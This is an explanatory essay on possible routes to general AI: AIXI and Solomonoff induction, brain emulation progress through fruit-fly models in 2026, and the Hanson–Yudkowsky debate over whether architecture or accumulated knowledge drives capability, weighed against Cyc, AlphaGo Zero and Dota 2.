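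Suppose a lamp has flashed red, green, red, green, red. A program that alternates the two colours forever might be 10 bits long, and one that shows these five flashes and then stays red might be 16 bits long. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/65,536. If these were the only two candidates, the method would give green a 64 in 65 chance of coming next, or about 98 percent. If the lamp then flashed red, that would rule out the first program.

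*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains that Solomonoff's predictions rapidly approach the true probabilities if a computable process generates the observations. The method needs no prior knowledge of the subject.

Hutter extended it from prediction to action. His agent, AIXI, acts, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats this until the end of its life. It chooses each action by this formula:

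aₖ = arg max<sub>aₖ</sub> Σ<sub>oₖrₖ</sub> … max<sub>aₘ</sub> Σ<sub>oₘrₘ</sub> [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ<sub>q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

In the formula, k is the current step and m is the last step of the agent's life. At each step, a is the action, o the observation and r the reward. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. Σ means "add up over all the possibilities", "max" means the highest value that any choice of action can achieve, and "arg max" means the action that achieves it. U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and q is a program that might be the agent's environment, with a length of ℓ(q) bits. The last Σ includes only the programs that, when U runs them with the actions a₁ to aₘ as input, produce exactly the listed observations and rewards, so it gives the total weight of all the environments that fit a given history.

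The pairs of max and Σ, one for each step from the present to the last, alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before it chooses the next. Evaluating them gives the best plan for every way events could turn out.

For example, suppose AIXI has two buttons and one press remaining. It has pressed the left button twice and received a reward of 1 each time. Two programs fit this history. In a 10-bit program, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In a 13-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 for the first two presses, and after that only the right button does. If there are no other candidates, the formula gives left a score of 1/1,024 and right a score of 1/8,192, so AIXI presses left. With more presses remaining and more candidate programs, AIXI will sometimes accept a lower reward now to learn something that increases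 its later rewards. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI needs no separate bonus for exploring, because the formula already favors exploring whenever the expected gain in later rewards outweighs the reward given up.

### Why the one-line definition will not run

The sum covers infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs. A short program that has printed nothing for a billion steps might be stuck or about to print the right history, in which case its weight could change the decision. A machine that approximates AIXI therefore cannot, in general, determine when it has settled on the right action.

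Planning is a separate obstacle. Even with the correct program for its environment, AIXI would have to examine every sequence of actions and results over its lifetime, and the number of sequences multiplies with each step. Hutter devised a computable version by limiting the length and running time of the programs it considers, but it is still far too slow to use.

The definition is also slightly less compact than it looks, because it leaves open the choice of U. The length of a program depends on the programming language. An interpreter of fixed length can translate between any two languages, so the choice makes little difference to an agent with endless experience. Genewein and colleagues warn that the choice may matter in practice. A learner with limited data would do much better if its language could express the common patterns of our world with short programs, and choosing such a language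 builds in knowledge.

Researchers have built crude approximations. One, from 2011, replaces the sum over all programs with a method from data compression and samples some possible futures instead of examining them all. Hutter reports that the same program learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a tiny version of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, see a looser connection with current AI. They describe a network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word as a limited approximation of a universal predictor. The theory would then imply that developers should add explicit planning, which is roughly what they do when they let a model search and reason before it answers. This is some reason to think one general method can achieve a lot. But Genewein and colleagues say the theory was not the main source of modern methods,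 and they call their own argument incomplete and inconclusive.

### How simple a strong predictor can be

Solomonoff's predictor is short but impossible to run. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, studied whether a short program that does run could come close to it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he measured the complexity of a sequence of 0s and 1s by the length of the shortest program that prints it. He counted a predictor as having learned a sequence if, after some point, it predicts every further digit correctly. He allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

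His proof takes any predictor and constructs a second program that runs it and prints the opposite of each forecast, so that a forecast of 1 produces a 0. The predictor is wrong about every digit of the resulting sequence. Yet the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, since the second program is just the predictor with a few extra instructions. Every simple predictor therefore fails on at least one simple sequence, and a predictor able to learn all sequences with a complexity of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long. The argument also covers predictors that give probabilities, because the second program can always print the digit with the lower predicted probability.

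Legg concluded that a theory of prediction cannot be elegant, highly general and computable all at once. He also proved that some prediction programs are so powerful that nobody can prove they have that power. This limit perhaps begins at around 1,000 bits of complexity. People would have to find such programs mainly by experiment.

These results are a much weaker objection to a simple learning algorithm than they first appear, because of another result in the same paper. Legg describes a single short program that eventually learns every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps to compute. For the hundredth digit, that allows about a million trillion trillion steps. Only sequences that exceed such limits require complex predictors, and they are practically impossible to compute. A robot or a language model has no need to predict them.

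Like Hutter's formula, Legg's program is short but needs an impossible amount of computing power, so it is no use to an engineer. To predict the digit after the hundredth, it would have to run every program of up to 100 bits, which would take about 10<sup>60</sup> steps. It could also make any number of mistakes before it finds the pattern.

Legg points out that his proof also works when complexity means computing time. A predictor that spends a limited time on each forecast will fail on some sequence that takes only slightly longer to generate. So no practical learner can be good at everything, however long its program is. A useful one has to find the kinds of pattern that actually occur, quickly and from limited data. Legg's theorem leaves open whether a short program can do that. He thought an answer would require restrictions on both the sequences and the predictors, and a much harder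 analysis.

### Whether people could work it out

Even if the genome contains a fairly short learning algorithm, people may not be able to understand it. Azerbayev (2022) uses the term "legibility hypothesis" for the claim that they can, and presents the dispute as a dialogue between two imaginary advisers to an AI researcher. Gottfried points out that one programmer wrote the first interpreter for the programming language Python, a program of about a megabyte. He thinks the world's scientists can surely handle the small part of the genome that concerns intelligence, and he puts their chance of working out an equivalent algorithm at 95 percent. Edmund puts it at 1 percent. He argues that evolution had no reason to make its work easy to read, and that the algorithm may depend on ideas entirely foreign to people. He would rather let large networks find it by learning from data.

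Both figures are guesses, and the arguments behind them are weak. A Python interpreter is easy to understand partly because a person designed it. Edmund's comparison with a program drawn at random from all programs of the same length is too pessimistic, because almost all such programs have no structure to understand, whereas a brain grows from rules that it reuses many times. Yudkowsky's example of the genetic code supports Edmund better, since it shows that evolution can get stuck with an awkward arrangement that any programmer would tidy up.

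People may not have to decipher the genome. Byrnes points out that the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds and worked out the rest by experiment. A learning algorithm that does the same job as the brain's would be enough, even if it worked differently.

Engineers already have one candidate, gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly making small adjustments to its parameters. Its basic rule fits on one line. Since the late 1980s, many scientists have believed that the brain could not work out the necessary adjustments the way artificial networks do. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that it could, and describes several long-standing proposals for how. If one of them is correct, people have already found an important part of the brain's algorithm without reading it from the genome. Otherwise, they have found a different method that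 also learns a great deal. Edmund's plan also relies on gradient descent, a learning algorithm that people wrote and can understand, though he is willing to leave the trained network it produces unread.

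## The case for copying the brain

A human brain already contains the architecture of a general intelligence and what it has learned over a lifetime. Supporters of brain emulation therefore think that copying a brain would require very precise measurement and a great deal of computing power, but not a theory of intelligence.

### A design that already works

A faithful copy avoids the risk that Yudkowsky saw in tidying up the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythms in which many neurons fire together. These rhythms may help the brain combine separate pieces of information into one concept. If they arise from the behaviour of individual neurons, a correct model of those neurons will produce them, even if its builders don't know about them.

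Copying also gives researchers a definite target, which AI research lacked in 2008. They can start with a worm, then copy a snail or an insect, then mice, larger mammals and finally people. At each stage they can compare the copy with the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation responds as the animal learned to. Once the method worked on one small brain, most of the remaining work would be scaling it up.

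Copying the brain still requires some theory, because researchers have to know how neurons behave, which measurements matter and what a healthy brain's activity looks like. It also assumes scale separation, meaning that details below some size don't affect what happens above it. Computers have this property, because small changes in a voltage don't matter as long as it still represents the same bit. If brains turn out to be more like turbulent fluids, whose smallest eddies affect the largest, emulation may be impossible.

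### Scanning, translation and simulation

To scan a brain, machines cut the dead, chemically preserved tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one. (A human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres across.) The thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide, so experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap wanted a resolution of 5 nanometres within each slice. One torn or missing slice interrupts every fibre that passed through it. Electron microscopes can show that two neurons are connected, but they reveal very little about the molecules that determine how one affects the other.

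Translation turns the images into a database of neurons, connections and their properties. Software corrects distortions, follows each fibre from slice to slice, and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. It sometimes splits a neuron or merges two, so people have to proofread the result. It is harder to estimate how strong each synapse is and how readily each neuron fires. Researchers must infer these properties from the cell's shape and type, or from recordings made while the animal was alive. Sandberg and Bostrom left open whether a scan would contain enough information.

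Simulation uses the database to calculate what every part of the brain does from one moment to the next. It can fail to different degrees. A model might produce realistic sleeping and waking activity but never learn, or it might learn as people generally do but lack the memories of the person scanned.

An emulated brain also needs a body and surroundings, since people deprived of sensation or movement begin to think and perceive less well within days. The body can be simple, but leaving out the spinal cord would cause problems because the cord learns too. An emulated person with somebody else's spinal cord might be practically paralysed for months while the brain and cord adapted to each other.

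### The 2008 estimates

Nobody knew in 2008 how much detail an emulation would need, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirements for several levels. The table shows the earliest years in which they expected a million dollars to buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time. The optimistic dates follow the trend in supercomputer prices, and the cautious dates follow the trend in ordinary computer prices.

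| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Optimistic date | Cautious date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2008 | 2023 |
| Firing of individual neurons | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each small section of a neuron | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 | 2068 |
| The same, plus about 100 chemicals in each section | 1 million | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 | 2087 |
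| Individual molecules | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111 | 2201 |

Simulating a brain at the electrical level, for example, would take 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second if the brain were divided into 10<sup>15</sup> sections, each updated 10,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations per update.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most experts expected the necessary level of detail to be in the second, third or fourth row of the table. The computing power required differs ten-million-fold across those rows. The roadmap concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrical models are enough.

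The optimistic date for individual neurons was wrong, since the first supercomputers to reach 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second appeared in 2022 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But processing speed is no longer the main obstacle, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of progress since the roadmap. The report estimates that simulating a mouse's 70 million neurons in a simple form takes about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, which one current AI chip can manage, but that four to seven such chips would be needed to hold the model's one to two terabytes of data in memory. The more basic problem is that researchers lack the measurements to put into the model.

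An emulation's program could be fairly short, since the same few rules might apply to billions of neurons, but the data describing the brain would be enormous.

### Why Hanson expected emulations first

In *Setting the Stage*, a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that he thought emulation was more likely than hand-coded AI to succeed first. Yudkowsky thought the opposite, though Hanson called the disagreement modest.

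Hanson favored emulation partly because a scan would capture a mind's accumulated content all at once, whereas programmers would have to enter it by hand. Emulating a brain requires good scanners, good models of brain cells and fast computers, and people were already improving all of these for other reasons. Computer makers, for example, had billions of customers to please.

Hanson also expected funding to arrive once success looked close. In *Emulations Go Foom*, he argued that an emulation would have little direct value if it cost more to run than any human wage, but that exclusive rights to one cheaper than most workers would be worth trillions of dollars. Sandberg and Bostrom note that money can buy microscopes and computers more easily than an understanding of how neurons work.

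This was a reasonable case against writing a mind by hand but a much weaker case against training one, because training can also gather content in bulk, from text and other data, without a brain scan.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who contributed guest posts to the debate, argued in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that the first project to emulate a brain could copy its best researchers and set the copies to work on improving the emulation software. Suppose a company scans ten excellent engineers and has enough hardware for 10,000 emulations. It can run a thousand copies of each, and if they make the software twice as efficient, the same hardware will run 20,000 emulations. Shulman thought a small lead could grow very quickly this way. Hanson also expected explosive growth, but thought it would be spread across many competing businesses.

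How suddenly emulated people would arrive depends partly on which technology matures last. If computing power comes last, emulated mice will appear years before emulated people, which will give some warning. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that if scanning or neuroscience comes last, there may already be enough computing power to go from emulating simple animals to emulating people very rapidly.

In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman considered a world in which many emulations compete to rent hardware. If one accountant's emulation does slightly better work than another's, it can pay slightly more for computer time, and soon nearly every emulated accountant will be a copy of the better one. The others will lose their hardware and cease to exist. Shulman doubted that they would all accept this quietly. Copying a human mind also copies its reasons to object to such treatment, which a designer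 might be able to leave out of an engineered mind.

### Borrowing the layout without the synapses

Engineers can also copy only part of the brain's design. Hiroshi Yamakawa (2021) describes one such plan in *The whole brain architecture approach*, which takes its name from a Japanese research initiative he helped found. The plan's central hypothesis is that the brain combines modules that machine learning can imitate one by one, and that connecting the artificial modules in the same pattern would produce a general intelligence.

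Researchers first use anatomy to chart which brain regions send signals to which others. They then propose a function for each region that fits both its connections and the brain's overall behaviour. Engineers build a learning module for each function and connect the modules according to the chart. One module might store recent events, as the hippocampus does, while another learns from reward which action to choose, as the basal ganglia seem to do. The engineers don't copy individual synapses, so the system has to learn its own content.

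Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a map of 100,000 brain regions and the 10 million connections between them would need only 30 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. But building from such a map gives up the main attraction of copying, because someone has to understand what each region does. According to their roadmap, a detailed model needs a huge number of simple facts, while a more abstract one needs fewer facts that are much harder to discover.

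The brain's layout could save engineers a lot of trial and error if Minsky was right that intelligence depends on hundreds of different parts. But it may add little that training would not produce anyway if intelligence comes almost entirely from one learning algorithm.

### What a copy might lose

The computer scientist Jeff Clune objects in *AI-GAs* (2019) that copying the brain in detail gives up the benefits of abstraction. A brain cell does many things, such as repairing itself and taking in nutrients, that may have nothing to do with thinking. An engineer who knew what the cell contributed to thought could replace its chemistry with a few lines of arithmetic, but someone who does not know has to reproduce all of it. In the 2008 estimates, simulating the detailed electrical state of neurons takes 10,000 times as much computing power as simulating only their firing.

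Supporters can reply that later emulations could be simpler than the first. Some experts at the 2007 workshop expected early emulations to include details that later versions would drop. With a working copy, researchers could remove one feature at a time and see whether anything changed, which they cannot do with a living person. This is a good reply about the long run, but Clune was mainly concerned with which route would reach general AI fastest, and simplifying later versions does not reduce the work needed to build the first one.

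Another objection is that work on emulation may produce a different kind of AI before it produces a person. Researchers might learn enough from brain scans to build a powerful learning system but still be unable to reproduce anybody's memories or character. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that this could happen if, for example, someone managed to use the cortex's circuits and learning rules as a general learning system. It would be a success for AI, but such a partial copy could have a human's ability to learn without a human's concern for other people. That would defeat one reason for emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, the hope that a machine built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values.

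A map of every neuron and connection, called a connectome, may also omit too much about how living cells behave. It does not show how strongly a synapse acts or how the synapse changes with experience. This is currently the most serious objection, and researchers have been able to test it on small animals.

### Worms and flies

Researchers have had a published wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons, since 1986, but no one has completely emulated the worm. When researchers activated individual neurons in its head and recorded the effects on others, across 23,433 pairs, signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the map. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no synapse with.

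A 2024 model called BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's zigzag crawling towards a chemical. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail and controls a virtual body with 96 muscles. Its makers had electrical recordings from only five representative neurons, so they grouped the rest by function to estimate their properties. They then adjusted the synapses until the whole network's activity resembled that of real worms, which makes the model partly copied and partly trained.

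The best results so far come from fruit flies. In 2024, Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 survey, and his colleagues used a wiring map of a female fly's brain to build a model with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers assumed that every synapse had the same basic strength and every neuron was silent until stimulated. They left out direct electrical links between neurons and treated chemicals such as dopamine as simple excitation.

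The fly brain model has only one fitted number, the strength of a synapse, which was set so that activating the fly's sugar sensors would make the neuron that extends its mouthparts fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. The model then predicted which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and it was right in 91 percent of 164 comparisons with experiments on real flies. With so little fitting, the wiring map must account for most of this accuracy, which is strong evidence that a connectome can explain some behaviour without much knowledge of individual cells. But feeding and grooming are short, well-studied responses, and the model does not learn.

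In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the fly's brain model has over 125,000 neurons and traces the model to Shiu's paper. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) reports that every 15 milliseconds the system passes signals from the virtual world to the model's sensory neurons and reads commands from a handful of other neurons. For instance, two types of neuron control turning, and another sets the forward speed.

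Those commands do not explain how the virtual fly moves its legs. In a real fly, the nerve cord, its version of a spinal cord, handles much of this movement. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asks how a brain model that apparently lacked a nerve cord could control a body. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, reports that Eon Systems joined three published datasets using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network with reward. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the fly a work in progress and a first step.

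An experiment at the University of Washington shows why realistic walking is weak evidence that a simulated fly's copied brain controls its body. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring map to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the simulated body walked very much like a fly. Since a worm has no legs, the trained network must have supplied the skill, and a similar network could do the same for a fly's brain. Shiu's predictions are better evidence than any video because the researchers checked them in real flies.

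Two new maps of the fly nervous system include the nerve cord. One, published in *Nature* in June 2026, covers about 160,000 neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that many behaviours depend on local circuits for the body parts involved, with no single command centre in the brain. The lack of a nerve cord in earlier models is therefore a serious gap. In September, another team published a map of a male's 166,000 neurons. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes this map as the first chance to compare the sexes synapse by synapse.

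Within days, hobbyists were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code behind several of these videos and found that most did not show a complete path from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one piece of music and could not play others.

### Mice and people

In 2025 the MICrONS research consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of its brain. The researchers first recorded the activity of roughly 75,000 neurons there while the mouse was alive, for nearly 20 hours in all. They then sliced and scanned the same tissue, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. With both kinds of data from one animal, researchers can test whether a neuron's structure predicts what it does. But by January 2025, people had proofread only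 about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals away from the neurons.

Larger models exist, but they rely on more guesswork. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex with 14.2 billion synapses. It had no wiring map of that tissue, so it placed reconstructed cells in a virtual block and connected them where their branches came close together. It then removed connections to match the densities seen in real brains. The model's activity resembled a real rat's in several respects, but Zanichelli and colleagues caution that many different settings can produce similar activity, so a match does not show that the wiring is right.

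Another group trained a neural network without using the brain's wiring. It learned from 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films to predict how individual neurons would respond to new films. The network is a simulation, not an emulation, but it suggests that training may reproduce what a piece of brain does more quickly than copying it.

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain. In a 2023 report, the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that imaging one would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. It expected human proofreading to add another $7 billion to $21 billion, as Schons recounts in *Building Brains on a Computer*. AI now makes far fewer tracing errors than it did then, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it could reduce the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging.

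Better tracing does not provide the missing recordings. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual neurons only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain, and no foreseeable method can record all 70 million neurons at once. Researchers would have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. They hope to learn how to do this from worms, flies and young zebrafish, where they can measure neurons' behaviour as well as their structure and chemistry.

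Eon said in March that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The imaging alone would take longer than two years at the pace of the Wellcome plan, so Eon will need to image much faster or infer much of the wiring in its model.

The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and researchers have fully proofread 104 of them. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, thinks human brain emulation is probably a few decades away. Even the fly models have not yet passed the test proposed in the 2008 roadmap, in which an animal learns something and its emulation remembers it.

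## Design against accumulated knowledge: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and its outcome

Hanson preferred copying the brain partly because he thought a mind's abilities come mostly from its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought the machinery that acquires knowledge mattered far more. They argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, and again before a live audience in 2011. Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected the exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

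Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a scenario in which one AI improves so fast that it far surpasses everything else in the world within weeks, or even hours. Yudkowsky thought this likely and Hanson did not. If ability comes mainly from architecture, a small team that finds a better one could gain an enormous lead, but no team could get far ahead of everyone else if ability comes mainly from knowledge, which takes a long time to gather and is scattered among millions of people.

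### Hanson's case for many small insights

Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as a precedent. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. Six years later the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and an early form of the linked text that the web now uses. If a few big insights could produce a runaway lead, this team should have had one. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs not only a few key insights but also thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

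He also compared minds to cities. New York works well because people got many details right, and nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and use it to build one that makes all the others obsolete. Hanson thought minds had too many interdependent parts for anyone to redesign them all at once. Yudkowsky saw the same interdependence as a reason to plan the parts together.

After the live debate, Hanson added in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that older AI researchers usually recognised a new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones. He wrote that most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, and that most of the recent big ones came from combining many small contributions. He expected superintelligent machines to exist one day, but thought their abilities would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources".

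### Yudkowsky's case for architecture

Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees share about 95 percent of our DNA and have brains with much the same overall layout as ours. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet humans alone build cities. He suggested that a few late changes to a mind's design might produce a huge jump in ability, but he called this only a light suggestion because the two species had been separate long enough for many changes to add up.

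His main argument was that an AI that redesigned itself would create feedback, as an investor does by reinvesting interest, because it would be improving the system that makes the improvements. Someone who holds a bond paying $10 a year and spends the interest has received $30 after three years. That total grows linearly, as y = mt, where m is the yearly payment and t is time. Someone who buys more bonds with the interest earns interest on those too, so their holding grows exponentially, at the rate dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate.

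Yudkowsky did not think such simple equations could describe a real AI. He expected self-improvement either to stall or to explode, and compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 further improvements, ten initial improvements grow to a total of 100 before the process stops. If the average is 1.1, the process keeps accelerating. Lenat's Eurisko had stalled because its improved rules of thumb led to only a few further improvements.

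In 2011 Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights were still missing, and at one point suggested that one or two important ones might be enough. He also thought that an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's. He based this on his low opinion of evolution's design and of the brain's slow neurons, but admitted that his estimate had "no real numbers behind it".

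Hanson instead attributed the gap between people and chimpanzees to accumulated culture. Language let people pass on their knowledge more precisely, and free hands gave them more use for that knowledge. Culture brings little benefit until there is enough of it, after which knowledge accumulates quickly. A modest change in the brain could therefore have had enormous consequences without making any individual much cleverer.

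Hanson imagined people with better brains living alone in a forest, and said the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have so much accumulated knowledge. In reply to a similar argument, Yudkowsky said that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. Both can be right, because intelligence may need both a capable brain and accumulated knowledge, and showing that one is necessary does not make the other unimportant. Neither example shows which of the two AI developers would find harder to get.

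The live audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it. Hanson gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

### Cyc and knowledge entered by hand

In 2023 a pseudonymous reviewer searched the book for predictions that events had since tested and asked whose followers would have been less surprised by the results. Hanson came out slightly ahead overall, but Yudkowsky clearly won on Lenat's Cyc project.

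Cyc stores facts as relations between labelled items. To record that Bob is an engineer, someone links the item "Bob" to the item "engineer" through a relation called "works as". A reasoning program can combine these facts into long proofs. By 2023 the company behind Cyc reported about 25 million entries. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that machines learned slowly because they knew so little. He expected that a system with enough hand-entered knowledge would keep learning by asking questions and reading. In 1993 he and R. V. Guha called content the bottleneck in AI and described Cyc's software as scaffolding for gathering it.

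Hanson found this reasonable. He expected other serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat thought. Yudkowsky called Cyc hopeless and proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string of letters. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well after this change, but he thought the test would reveal almost no knowledge in Cyc except a little simple mathematics. Hanson objected that replacing every word a person spoke or heard with a random one would also ruin that person's ability to converse.

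Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. In 2011 Hanson himself wrote that Cyc still did not learn fast and might have too little content, or content of the wrong kind. Today's leading models learned without its database. But Hanson's objection was also good, because language models learn from symbols that begin with no meaning. A model receives each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary number, and it would learn just as well if its developers shuffled all those numbers before training. It learns how words relate from their use in an enormous amount of text, whereas Cyc had only the relations that people had entered. Lenat was right that a machine could gain a lot by reading, but it did not need millions of hand-written facts first, as he had thought.

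Yudkowsky was also right that AI would get ahead of brain emulation. The reviewer gave him only a little credit for this, since both men had been very unsure of the dates. His case has grown stronger since then, because the most complete emulations are still of worms and flies.

### What AlphaGo Zero learned from

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that bore more directly on the debate. Silver and Hassabis (2017) described learning without human knowledge as a long-standing ambition of AI research. AlphaGo Zero plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Earlier versions first learned from games between human experts, and one of them beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

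*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program with a single neural network. The network gives a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times, using the network to choose which lines of play to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. It returns most often to the moves it continues to rate highly.

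Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 30 percent, but 1,280 of the 1,600 looks ahead begin with that move. The search has found that the move is better than it first seemed, so training pushes the network's probability for it towards 80 percent. Once the game is over, training also pushes the forecast towards the actual result. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better examples for the next round. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this number:

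l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and v is the network's forecast of z. For each move, π is the share the search gave it and p is the probability the network gave it. Σ sums over all the moves. The last term discourages very large parameter values, where θ is the parameters and c is a small constant.

The program started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was better than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0, running on 4 of Google's specialised AI chips while its opponent used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and this network won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but also had human games and hand-made features. Master had won all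 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate expert players. This network improved faster at first and always predicted human moves better, but within a day the self-taught program could beat it. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later preferred some that were new to human players. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn.

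The design did include some knowledge of Go. The program had a perfect copy of the rules, a network whose layout matched the board's grid, and the information that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. Its architecture also mattered a lot. Using a newer type of network and combining two networks into one each added about 600 rating points, enough to win about 97 percent of games against an opponent without that change.

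### What the Go result showed

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Players had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and a program that ignored it had become stronger than one that used it. He thought this supported his earlier slogan that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap." He also argued that Hanson would have expected a leading program to need many components from many companies, whereas a single laboratory had built this one from a simple design. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without rewriting themselves. Yudkowsky admitted he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

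Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another in a long line of simple, general tools. Computers have long sorted lists and fitted lines to data better than any person, and programmers use these tools in thousands of products. Most problems still need complicated combinations of such tools, and he thought the details of the combination usually matter more than the overall architecture. He had claimed that a handful of good tools would not be enough to do most of the work in the world economy, not that nobody would find another one.

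The result was good evidence against the idea that human expertise is indispensable. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can simulate the game exactly and very quickly. A trainee surgeon cannot practise operations at that speed and see how each patient does. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, writing that Hanson's side could now say the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn however fast one thinks. He suggested watching for evidence against that assumption.

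Hanson has described what evidence would change his mind. A reader proposed two kinds: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, and long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that these were the most relevant kinds. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also said he would be influenced by examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and by evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

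The consensus about the brain has not appeared, but language models have supplied a good deal of the second kind of evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much of its argument also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had outperformed many specialised programs using a simple standard design and a great deal of computing power. In his 2017 reply, Hanson mentioned his earlier estimate that AI might need centuries to reach human level at past rates of progress. That estimate now looks much too long.

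### Dota 2 and the knowledge hidden in a reward

The 2023 reviewer counted two later game-playing systems, DeepMind's for StarCraft II and OpenAI's for Dota 2, partly in Hanson's favor, saying that neither could learn without starting from human data. Both games are closer to ordinary life than Go is, because players cannot see everything and must act in real time.

The reviewer was wrong about Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. OpenAI (2018) reported that its system began with random parameters and learned entirely by playing against itself, without recordings of human games. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. The reviewer's claim is fairer for StarCraft. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) notes that DeepMind's StarCraft training used statistics from human games to guide choices such as what to build first.

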